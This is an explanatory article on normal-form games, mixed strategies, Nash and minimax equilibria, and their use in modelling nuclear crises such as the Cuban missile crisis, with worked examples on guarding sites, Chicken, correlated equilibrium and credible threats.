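# Normal-form games, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium in deterrence and strategic AI

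## What a normal-form game is and what makes a Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its basic model, the normal-form game, lists the players, the strategies open to each, and a number for how much each player values every combination of those strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Economists use both ideas to study prices and auctions, and strategists have applied them to nuclear crises, treaty inspection and security patrols. Computer scientists have built poker programs on them, and people who worry about advanced AI now use them to reason about arms races, sabotage, and conflict between humans and machines.

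The mathematician John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), asked how one of n players should play to get the best result he can. This is difficult because each player controls only part of what determines his result, and the other players face the same problem. The historian Tinne Hoff Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann’s Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, recounts that von Neumann was willing to treat almost any event as a game of strategy, but his proof that a solution exists covered only games between two players with exactly opposed interests. John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton, removed both restrictions. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined the equilibrium and proved that every finite game has one. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a fuller account. Both papers assume that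 the players act independently, without coalitions.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A finite normal-form game has players numbered 1 to n. Player i has a finite set Sᵢ of pure strategies. One pure strategy from each player makes a combination s = (s₁, …, sₙ), and player i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number uᵢ(s) to every combination. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell contains the row player's payoff followed by the column player's. Each payoff depends on the whole combination. If it depended only on the player's own strategy, the players would face n separate decision problems.

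A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes an action for every situation the player could face. Suppose player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 sees the choice and then picks Left or Right. Player 2 has two actions but four pure strategies: always Left, always Right, Left after Top and Right after Bottom, or the reverse. The table for this game therefore has two rows and four columns. Von Neumann introduced this idea, which lets a table represent a game with many moves, because each player can choose a whole plan at the start without knowing the others' plans. He also accounted for chance events, such as dice rolls and card shuffles, by replacing each uncertain result with its expected value.

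Writing a game as a table can make it very large. A player who faces ten separate occasions with two actions on each has 1,024 pure strategies, and real poker has far more. The table also leaves out who moved first and what the players could see. Those details matter for judging whether a threat is credible, as in nuclear crises.

### What the payoff numbers mean

Payoffs measure how much a player values each outcome, not money or lives saved, on a scale built so that expected values can be compared. *An Introduction to Game Theory* (Osborne, 2000), a standard textbook, explains why ranking the outcomes is not enough. If someone prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, the ranking doesn't show whether that person would choose *b* for certain or an even chance of *a* and *c*. A person whose payoffs for *a*, *b* and *c* are 10, 9 and 0 prefers *b* to any gamble between *a* and *c* with less than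 a 9/10 chance of *a*. A person whose payoffs are 10, 1 and 0 prefers the gamble as soon as the chance of *a* exceeds 1/10. The two people rank the outcomes identically but would behave very differently in a crisis. Payoffs already include attitudes to risk, so an analyst who adds a further allowance for risk aversion counts it twice.

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions on a person's preferences under which such a scale exists. The scale has no natural zero or unit. One can assign any two numbers to the best and worst outcomes, provided the best gets the larger, and the person's preferences then determine the numbers for the outcomes in between. A payoff of 3 for one player therefore cannot be equated with a payoff of 3 for another, but Nash's definition of equilibrium does not require comparing payoffs between players.

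People's choices do not always fit a payoff scale. Osborne reports an experiment with hypothetical prizes in which subjects make two choices. The first is between $2 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $2 million and a 10% chance of $10 million. A significant fraction of subjects choose the certain $2 million in the first and the 10% chance of $10 million in the second. No assignment of payoffs can produce both choices, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $2 million removed from each option. Experiments with stakes small enough for a research budget find few such violations. This is only mildly reassuring, because several of the games to which analysts apply the theory have stakes closer to those of the hypothetical prizes.

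### Mixed strategies and best responses

A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's pure strategies. Von Neumann pictured a player who fills an urn with numbered slips in chosen proportions, draws one slip before play begins, and plays the strategy with that number. A pure strategy is the special case in which one number has probability 1. A behavioural strategy instead randomises separately at each decision, and poker illustrates the difference.

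When everyone mixes, player i's expected payoff is a sum over all combinations of pure strategies, each weighted by its probability:

Uᵢ(σ) = Σₛ σ₁(s₁) × σ₂(s₂) × … × σₙ(sₙ) × uᵢ(s)

The probabilities multiply because the players draw independently. Collecting the terms that share the same strategy of player i gives a more useful form, in which σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i:

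Uᵢ(σ) = Σ σᵢ(sᵢ) × Uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), summed over the pure strategies sᵢ in Sᵢ

The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the pure strategies it mixes. Most of what comes next follows from this.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure strategies in the mix, so it cannot exceed the payoff from the best pure strategy. It can equal that payoff only if every pure strategy in the mix is itself a best response. A player with good reason to mix would therefore do equally well by playing any one of those pure strategies. This is odd, and the worked example below will make it easier to explain.

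A player can rule out some strategies without knowing anything about the opponent. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do, and a strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the others do. The dominating strategy may be a mixed one. In one of Osborne's examples, a player has three strategies whose payoffs against the opponent's two are (1, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 3). Neither the second nor the third always beats the first, but an even mix of them gives an expected payoff of 2 or 1.5, so the mix strictly dominates the first. No equilibrium gives positive probability to a strictly dominated strategy. Deleting one player's dominated strategies may also make some of another player's strategies dominated, so repeated deletion is often the quickest way to shrink a game.

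Weak dominance, where one strategy is never worse than another and sometimes better, does not justify the same deletion. In an example from Nash, both players receive 1 if both choose their first strategy, and both receive 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second strategy is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone, even though the first strategy weakly dominates the second. Nash called this equilibrium an example of instability. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies, so an analyst who ignores the other equilibria will always have at least one left.

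### The equilibrium condition

A combination σ* is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the rest:

Uᵢ(σ*) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every mixed strategy σᵢ

To check this condition, we only need to consider deviations to pure strategies, even though a player with two or more pure strategies has infinitely many mixtures of them. A mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so if a mixed deviation earned more than Uᵢ(σ*), at least one pure strategy in it would too. A game with two players and ten pure strategies each therefore needs twenty comparisons.

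The same fact yields the indifference condition, which is used in almost every calculation in the subject. Let E be player i's expected payoff in equilibrium. No pure strategy earns more than E, or the player would switch to it. E is also the weighted average of what the pure strategies in the player's mix earn, so if one of them earned less than E, another would have to earn more, which is impossible. Hence every pure strategy that the player uses with positive probability earns exactly E, and every unused one earns E or less. Conversely, any combination of strategies that meets these conditions for every player is an equilibrium.

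To find a mixed equilibrium, one can guess which pure strategies each player uses, set the expected payoffs of each player's used strategies equal, solve for the probabilities, and check that no unused strategy would do better. In an example from Osborne, one player's three pure strategies earn 5/3, 4/3 and 5/3 against the opponent's mix. The player can therefore mix the first and third in equilibrium but must play the second with probability zero.

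Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an announcement test that an equilibrium passes: if all the players announced their strategies simultaneously, nobody would want to change their own. A player using a mixed strategy would announce the probabilities but not the result of the draw. An adviser to all the players should therefore recommend an equilibrium, because under any other advice at least one player would do better by ignoring it if everyone else followed theirs. Negotiators can treat an equilibrium as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement, because each side wants to keep it if the other does. Someone who wants to predict behaviour can treat it as the point where people stop changing their strategies after playing repeatedly and adjusting.

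This last use, prediction, is least reliable in one-off conflicts. Holt and Roth point out that many military and political confrontations happen only once, so the players have no past play to learn from. They must guess what the other side will do by reasoning alone, and such guesses are likely to be imprecise. Even in the laboratory, equilibrium predicts behaviour well only in some games. Behaviour converges to it quickly in those games, but in others it remains a poor predictor however long the subjects play.

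### A worked example with two sites and one guard

A defender can guard site A or site B, and an attacker can strike one of them. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The attacker gains nothing from striking a guarded site, 3 from striking A unguarded, and 1 from striking B unguarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

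| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guards A** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Defender guards B** | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every pair one player would rather switch. If the defender guards A, the attacker prefers to strike B, and the defender then prefers to guard B. The attacker then prefers to strike A, which makes the defender prefer to guard A again.

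So at least one player must mix, and in fact both must, because a player who was certain to do one thing would give the other a single best reply. Let the defender guard A with probability p. A strike on A succeeds when the guard is at B, so it earns the attacker 3(1 − p) on average. A strike on B succeeds when the guard is at A and earns p. The attacker mixes only if the two are equal:

3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4

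Now let the attacker strike A with probability q. If the defender guards A, the expected loss is 1 − q, from strikes on B. If the defender guards B, it is 3q. The defender mixes only if these are equal:

1 − q = 3q, which gives q = 1/4

Summing over the four combinations of moves confirms the payoff. The defender guards A and the attacker strikes B with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, which yields 1. The defender guards B and the attacker strikes A with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which yields 3. The other two combinations yield 0. The total is 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4. This is the value of the game, which is both the attacker's expected gain and the defender's expected loss.

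If the defender guards A with any probability other than 3/4, an attacker who notices can increase the defender's expected loss. When the defender splits the guard's time evenly, the attacker does best by always striking A, and the expected loss is 3/2. That is 3/4 more than the value of the game, and this excess is the strategy's exploitability. A defender who always guards A loses 1 on every strike at B. Guarding A four times in five, which is only slightly too often, makes B the better target and raises the expected loss to 4/5.

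### Why the other side's incentives set the mix

In equilibrium the attacker goes for B three times out of four, even though A is worth three times as much. A's extra value instead leads the defender to guard A most of the time.

If A gains symbolic value, so that hitting it is worth 9 to the attacker instead of 3, while the defender's losses stay at 3 and 1, the game is no longer zero-sum. The attacker's indifference condition becomes 9(1 − p) = p, so the defender must now guard A with probability 9/10. The defender's own condition, 1 − q = 3q, doesn't include the attacker's payoffs, so the attacker still strikes A a quarter of the time. The defender's expected loss stays at 3/4, while the attacker's expected gain rises from 3/4 to 9/10.

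In general, each player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium make the other player indifferent between the strategies the other player mixes. Using the equilibrium to predict an adversary's behavior therefore requires estimates of one's own side's payoffs, while using it to choose one's own mix requires estimates of the adversary's payoffs, which are usually harder to get.

At p = 3/4 the attacker earns the same from A, from B and from any mixture. In equilibrium it still strikes A with probability 1/4, because p = 3/4 and 1/4 are the only probabilities at which neither player has a reason to change. Osborne is clear that the theory does not have players consciously choosing probabilities to keep their opponents indifferent. Individual attackers need not randomize either. If a quarter of a large population of attackers always strike A and the rest always strike B, a defender who meets one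 at random faces the same odds.

*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) summarises a better answer, which the economist John Harsanyi gave in 1973. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, perhaps because the road to site A is muddy today, and only that player knows by how much on a given occasion. Each player then typically has one best action and takes it without randomising, but the choices look random to an opponent who cannot see the mud. Harsanyi proved that as the variations shrink to zero, the frequencies of these choices approach a mixed equilibrium of the original game, and that almost any mixed equilibrium can be reached in this way. The argument does much to justify the concept of a mixed equilibrium, though it makes the fairly demanding assumption that each player knows how the other's payoffs vary.

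### The minimax theorem

Zero-sum games offer a more direct reason to play the equilibrium mix, which von Neumann gave in 1928. Suppose each player in the two-site game plans for the worst. With pure strategies, the attacker can guarantee only 0, because the guard might be at whichever site he strikes, and the defender can limit the loss to 1 by guarding A. The result between these two guarantees depends on who outguesses whom. Mixing closes the gap, because an attacker who strikes A with probability 1/4 expects at least 3/4 whatever the defender does, and a defender who guards A with probability 3/4 expects to lose at most 3/4 whatever the attacker does.

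Von Neumann proved that the gap always closes. Write h(ξ, η) for the expected payoff of the first player when the two players use mixed strategies ξ and η. For every finite two-player zero-sum game,

max over ξ of min over η of h(ξ, η) = min over η of max over ξ of h(ξ, η)

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Their common value is called the value of the game. Kjeldsen notes that von Neumann presented the work at Göttingen in December 1926, and that the French mathematician Émile Borel had written about the same kind of game a few years earlier but had not managed to prove the theorem. Von Neumann's proof, which one biographer called a tour de force, was difficult and covered a wider class of functions than games require.

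The guarantee is useful in practice because a defender who guards A with probability 3/4 does not need to know whether the attacker is clever, fanatical or confused, provided the estimate of the attacker's gains is right. The usual complaint, which Kjeldsen also records, is that the solution is too defensive. If an attacker is obsessed with A and strikes it every time, a defender who sticks to the equilibrium mix still loses 3/4 on average, while a defender who had noticed the obsession would always guard A and lose nothing. Playing the equilibrium protects against an opponent who can find your mistakes, but it does not exploit some of the opponent's mistakes.

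A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The players therefore don't need to coordinate on which equilibrium to play. Nash could not guarantee either property for other games.

### Nash's existence theorem

Nash proved that every finite game, with any number of players and any payoffs, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. For two-player zero-sum games, his theorem is equivalent to von Neumann's minimax theorem.

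The 1951 proof is short enough to sketch. Take any combination σ of mixed strategies. For each player i and each pure strategy s of that player, let gᵢ(s) be what the player would gain by switching to s while the others stay put, or zero if the switch would not help:

gᵢ(s) = max(0, Uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(σ))

Next, shift every player's probabilities towards the strategies that offer a gain, dividing so that they still add up to 1:

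new σᵢ(s) = (σᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)) / (1 + Gᵢ), where Gᵢ is the sum of player i's gains over all pure strategies

This rule turns each combination of mixed strategies into another one, and it does so continuously, so a small change in σ makes only a small change in the result. The set of all combinations is closed (it includes its own edges), bounded (it does not extend to infinity) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that any continuous rule that sends such a set into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

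It remains to show that every fixed point of the rule is an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies that player i plays with positive probability, at least one earns no more than the player's average payoff, so its gain is zero. The rule therefore only divides that strategy's probability by 1 + Gᵢ. At a fixed point this probability doesn't change, so Gᵢ must be zero. No player can then gain from any pure deviation, which, as shown above, is enough for an equilibrium.

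The year before, Nash had used a more general theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. He wrote there that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Kjeldsen found no mention of fixed points in von Neumann's 1928 proof, although a modern reader can extract one from it. Von Neumann made the connection to fixed points in a 1937 paper on a model of an expanding economy.

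Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some point unchanged, but the proof doesn't give a method for finding that equilibrium. Applying the rule can move a player away from it. In the two-site game, if both players start at even odds, the attacker would earn 3/2 from A and 1/2 from B, an average of 1, so A offers a gain of 1/2. The rule then raises the attacker's probability of striking A from 1/2 to 2/3, which is further from the equilibrium value of 1/4.

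The theorem also requires the game to be finite. If two players each name a whole number and the larger wins, there is no equilibrium, because at least one player can always improve their chance of winning by switching to a large enough number. Later results extend the theorem to many games with infinitely many strategies, given suitable conditions on the strategy sets and payoffs.

### What existence does not guarantee

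Existence is a weaker assurance than it sounds, and Nash's 1951 paper illustrated its limits with two-by-two games.

A game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, as the two-site game showed. This can also happen in games that are not zero-sum. In Nash's first example, the payoffs do not sum to a constant, and in the only equilibrium one player uses their first strategy with probability 9/16 and the other uses theirs with probability 7/17.

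A game can have more than one Nash equilibrium. In another of his examples, both players receive 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not. Matching on either strategy is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both players choose by tossing a coin and expect to lose 4.5 each. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but both would do better if they switched together to matching choices. The definition leaves open how players settle on one equilibrium among several, a question that becomes pressing in a nuclear crisis.

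Finally, an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. Nash's second example gives both players 1 if both choose their first strategy and −1 if both choose their second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the second gets 10 and the other gets −10. The second strategy is dominant for each player, so in equilibrium each gets −1 when both could have had 1. This game, which Nash did not name, has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Holt and Roth trace the Prisoner's Dilemma to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950, designed to show that the equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard there and made up the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. Players in that experiment and a great many later ones often managed some cooperation.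 Holt and Roth still think the equilibrium is useful in such cases, because it shows that cooperation will be hard to sustain.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken are symmetric two-by-two games that recur throughout the literature on conflict. In each, a player can cooperate or defect, and four payoffs define the game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (temptation), and the cooperator gets S (sucker). Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating means joining a hunt for a stag, which takes two people to catch, and defecting means going after a hare instead. In Chicken, cooperating means yielding and defecting means standing firm.

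| Game | Ordering of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 2, 1, 0 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 2, 3, 2, 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 6, 3, 0, 1 | One defects and the other cooperates, either way round |

Two comparisons distinguish the games. Comparing T with R gives the best reply to an opponent who cooperates, and comparing P with S gives the best reply to one who defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply in both cases. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply is to do whatever the other player does, and in Chicken it is to do the opposite. The Stag Hunt and Chicken each also have a mixed equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt's mixed equilibrium, with the payoffs shown, each player hunts the stag with probability 2/3, which makes the stag worth 3 × 2/3 = 2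 on average, the same as the hare.

Changing a single payoff can turn one game into another. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 4 in the table's Prisoner's Dilemma makes it a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Lowering the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to −1 instead makes it Chicken, in which each player would rather back down than have both stand firm. An analyst modeling a real conflict has to rank the payoffs correctly before the theorems are useful, but in most real conflicts nobody can observe the payoffs directly.

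## Nuclear crises as a game of Chicken

Many analysts have described the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. At the height of the crisis his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, remarked that the two sides were "eyeball to eyeball" and that the other fellow had just blinked. On 28 October Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey eventually.

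The economist Thomas Schelling did most to establish the comparison. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he called a nuclear crisis a "competition in risk-taking", won by the side more willing to let the danger of war grow. In a 1971 article, the political scientist Glenn Snyder compared Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma as models of international conflict. Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, lays out the usual matrix for the crisis and then argues against it. In that matrix, the United States can blockade or launch an air strike, the Soviet Union can withdraw its missiles or keep them, and each side ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

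| Outcome | Ranks in Chicken (US, USSR) | Brams's ranks (US, USSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade, missiles withdrawn | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Blockade, missiles kept | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Air strike, missiles being withdrawn | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Air strike, missiles kept | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |

The crisis ended in the first row, which is not an equilibrium of Chicken. If the Soviets withdraw, the Americans do better by striking, and if the Americans only blockade, the Soviets do better by keeping the missiles. Brams also objects that the two sides did not choose simultaneously. The Soviets responded to a blockade already in place, and the Americans kept the air strike in reserve. American leaders also did not rank the outcomes as Chicken requires. In the game, the best American outcome is a strike combined with Soviet withdrawal, but Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, thought an immediate attack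 would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse".

Brams's own ranking has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so he explains the compromise with a different theory, in which the players start from an existing situation, take turns moving and look several moves ahead. If the Soviets abandoned the compromise and kept their missiles, the Americans would strike, the Soviets would withdraw, and the Americans would return to the blockade. These moves lead back to the compromise, so the Soviets have no reason to abandon it. The last move is the weak point in this explanation, because the Americans cannot undo an air strike by returning to the blockade.

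### Solving the game

Chicken is worth solving even if it fits the Cuban missile crisis badly, because it is one of the simplest games in which two sides that both dread war may still go to war. Suppose winning the confrontation has a payoff of 1, backing down has a payoff of −1, and war has a payoff of −D for each side. D is greater than 1, so backing down is better than war.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
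|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −D, −D |

Like every game of Chicken, this one has two pure equilibria, in which one side stands firm and the other yields. In his university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) points out that neither equilibrium looks much like a crisis, because there is nothing to fear when both sides know that one will submit.

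In the third equilibrium both sides mix. Suppose B stands firm with probability q. If A stands firm, it wins 1 with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. If A yields, it loses 1 with probability q and otherwise gets 0. A is willing to mix only if the two are equal:

(1 − q) − qD = −q, which gives q = 1/D

The game is symmetric, so A also stands firm with probability 1/D. The two choose independently, so war breaks out with probability 1/D². Slantchev works through the case D = 5. Both sides yield 64% of the time, only one yields 32% of the time, and war breaks out 4% of the time. When at least one side stands firm, the chance of war is 4/36, or about 11%. He concludes that a war which ruins both sides does not prove that their leaders were stupid, evil or irrational, because each may have taken a gamble that was worth taking and lost.

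### Whether more terrible weapons keep the peace

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each side stands firm | 10% | 1% |
| War | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss from war, per side | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Making war ten times worse makes it a hundred times less likely, so the expected loss from war falls to a tenth of what it was. This result falls well short of proving that terrible weapons keep the peace.

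D measures the cost of war relative to what is at stake. If winning is worth 10, backing down costs 10 and war costs 100, each side stands firm with probability 1/10, exactly as when D was 10. More destructive weapons therefore don't make war less likely if the stakes rise in proportion. The calculation also applies only to the mixed equilibrium. In the two pure equilibria, war never happens, whatever the value of D. Small risks also accumulate over repeated crises. A hundred independent crises, each with a 1% chance of war, carry a 63% chance of at least one war.

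The mixed equilibrium also predicts that the side with more to lose from war will stand firm more often. Suppose war has a payoff of −10 for the Americans and −100 for the Soviets. Each side's probability of standing firm has to make the other side indifferent between standing firm and backing down, so the Americans stand firm with probability 1/100 and the Soviets with probability 1/10. Hardly anyone who has studied crises believes this prediction, which is a good reason not to use the mixed equilibrium to predict who will back down.

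The Cuban missile crisis also casts doubt on the mixed equilibrium. Brams reports that Kennedy put the chance of war at between 1/3 and 1/2. Since the crisis had already begun, his estimate should be compared with the chance of war given that at least one side stands firm. That chance is 1/(2D − 1), where D is the harm of war divided by the harm of backing down. Kennedy's range implies a D between 1.5 and 2, so nuclear war would have been at most twice as bad for each side as backing down over Cuba, which is absurd. Either Kennedy was far too pessimistic, or the danger he had in mind did not come from two governments playing this mixed strategy.

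Whether or not the players are in equilibrium, standing firm is the better choice only if the other side's chance of standing firm is below 1/D. When D is 10, a leader therefore needs to be more than 90% sure that the other side will yield. When D is 100, the leader needs to be more than 99% sure. More destructive weapons raise the confidence needed to justify standing firm, but they may also make leaders more confident, because each can reason that nobody on the other side would be mad enough to fight.

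### Choosing between the equilibria

Slantchev recalls a radio interview with a senior member of Greenpeace, which planned to stop a large ship by sending activists in small boats into its path. Asked whether this was dangerous, the member said there was no risk because the ship would turn around. That answer correctly describes one equilibrium of Chicken. But the game has another equilibrium, in which the boats get out of the way, and a captain who expected that one would hold course.

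Schelling's answer to this kind of problem was the focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to expect it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The payoffs did not favor Grand Central over other meeting places, but it was prominent to the people he asked.

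A focal point works less well in Chicken, because the players disagree about which equilibrium they want. The status quo is an obvious candidate, since it implies that whoever is trying to change things should yield. But in October 1962 each side could claim to be defending the status quo, which for Washington was a Cuba without nuclear missiles and for Moscow, once the missiles had arrived, was a Cuba with them.

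Another solution is for the players to base their choices on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann defined a correlated equilibrium as a rule for sending such signals under which each player wants to follow its own signal if the others follow theirs. For example, when D = 10, a mediator could advise each side privately, telling both to yield 80% of the time, A to stand firm and B to yield 10% of the time, and B to stand firm and A to yield the remaining 10%.

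A side told to "stand firm" knows that the other has been told to "yield", so it obeys. Each side is told to yield nine times out of ten, and in one of those nine the other side is told to stand firm. A side told to yield therefore faces a firm opponent with probability 1/9, just above the 1/10 at which it would be indifferent, so it obeys too. The outcomes are almost the same as in the mixed equilibrium, where both sides yield 81% of the time, one side wins 18% of the time, and war occurs 1% of the time, except that with the mediator war never happens. Nobody has to enforce the advice, but both sides have to trust that the mediator is following the rule, which is hard for two governments that spy on each other.

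### What the players must know

If two rational leaders each expect the other to yield, both stand firm and the result is war. Neither has made a logical error, but the outcome is not an equilibrium, so rationality alone does not guarantee one.

In 1995, Aumann and the economist Adam Brandenburger worked out what players need to know for a Nash equilibrium to follow. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium, more or less by definition. When players are uncertain about each other's choices, the equilibrium lies in their beliefs. In a two-player game, it is enough that both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what probabilities the other assigns to their actions. If A knows B's beliefs about A and knows that B is rational, A can expect B to take only actions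 that are best responses to those beliefs. The same is true of B's expectations about A. Each belief, read as a mixed strategy, is then a best response to the other. With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players must also have started from the same prior probabilities, and their beliefs about each other must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

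These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players can reach an equilibrium by luck. Still, it is hard to argue that the two governments met them in 1962. According to Brams, the Soviets had expected the Americans not to attempt severe reprisals once the missiles were in place. Khrushchev was wrong about what Kennedy would do, and Kennedy had not expected the missiles, so the crisis arose from mistaken beliefs of the kind that the theorem assumes players do not have.

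### Threats that nobody would carry out

In deterrence, one side usually moves first. Suppose a challenger decides whether to hold back or attack. If it attacks, the defender decides whether to concede or retaliate. The challenger's payoff is listed first.

| | Defender would concede | Defender would retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger holds back** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Challenger attacks** | 1, 0 | −10, −10 |

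It is a Nash equilibrium for the challenger to hold back and the defender to promise retaliation. Attacking would lower the challenger's payoff from 0 to −10. The defender gets 2 whatever it has promised, because it never has to act on the promise. It is also an equilibrium for the challenger to attack and the defender to concede. Little in the table distinguishes the two equilibria, except that retaliating is weakly dominated.

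When the players move in sequence, the defender can respond to an attack by conceding, which gives it 0, or retaliating, which gives it −10, so it concedes. A challenger that anticipates this will attack and get 1. Zagare, in *Game Theory*, a textbook chapter on security studies, works through a game with the same structure and calls this procedure backward induction. The analyst starts with the last decision, works out what a rational player would do there, and uses the answer to settle the decision before it. The threat to retaliate fails because it is not credible, meaning that the defender would not want to carry it out if attacked.

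The German economist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a stricter definition of equilibrium. A subgame starts at a single decision, where the players know everything that happened before, and runs to the end of the game. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. The decision after an attack starts a subgame, and retaliating is not a best response there, so Selten's condition eliminates the equilibrium in which the threat of retaliation deters the attack. Likewise, a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is credible only if carrying it out would be a best response when the time came.

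This is awkward for nuclear deterrence, which rests on a promise to destroy another country when doing so can no longer save one's own. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably so that it cannot concede. It can put up a forfeit that it would lose by conceding. In the game above, a defender that would lose more than 10 in reputation by conceding would rather retaliate, so its threat is credible. The threatener can also leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational itself. Kennedy attempted the first two in his speech of 22 October, announcing that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring full retaliation.

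Some threats are credible without commitment devices. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking whether that was the right policy. Going to war over Poland had been a different sort of decision. In payoff terms, a country may value its homeland so highly that conceding is worse than fighting, but few countries value an ally that highly, let alone an island a thousand miles away.

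### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's other answer was that the threatener does not have to promise war. It only has to create a risk of war that it doesn't fully control. Suppose that an attack leads to retaliation with probability r, and otherwise to a concession. The challenger expects

(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−10) = 1 − 11r

from attacking and 0 from holding back. At r = 1/11 the two are equal, so a retaliation probability of 1/11 is enough to make holding back a best response, and anything higher makes it the only one. If war cost the challenger 100 instead of 10, a probability of 1/101 would do. This seems to me the best argument that nuclear weapons deter: the worse the war, the smaller the chance of it that a challenger will accept.

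Once the attack has happened, however, the defender would rather concede, which gives it 0, than run a 1/11 risk of war, which gives it −10/11. The threat works only if the defender can't call off the risk or gains something by running it. A blockade can provide such a gain. Suppose that each week of blockade carries a probability r of war. A challenger that waits another week for a concession expects 1 − 11r, so it prefers to withdraw if r is above 1/11. A defender that expects one week of blockade to make the challenger withdraw gets 2(1 − r) − 10r, which is better than conceding if r is below 1/6. If r is between 1/11 and 1/6, the defender therefore prefers the blockade to conceding, and the challenger prefers to withdraw.

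*We Haven’t Got But One More Day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) describes brinkmanship as creating a risk high enough to deter the adversary and low enough to accept oneself. It argues that both sides lost control over that risk in the Cuban crisis. On 27 October, for instance, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. A 2023 version develops the argument by modelling the crisis as a game of Chicken played over time, with both sides creating the danger. Such an accident also makes Kennedy's high estimate of the odds easier to understand than deliberate mixing does.

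### Powell's models of brinkmanship

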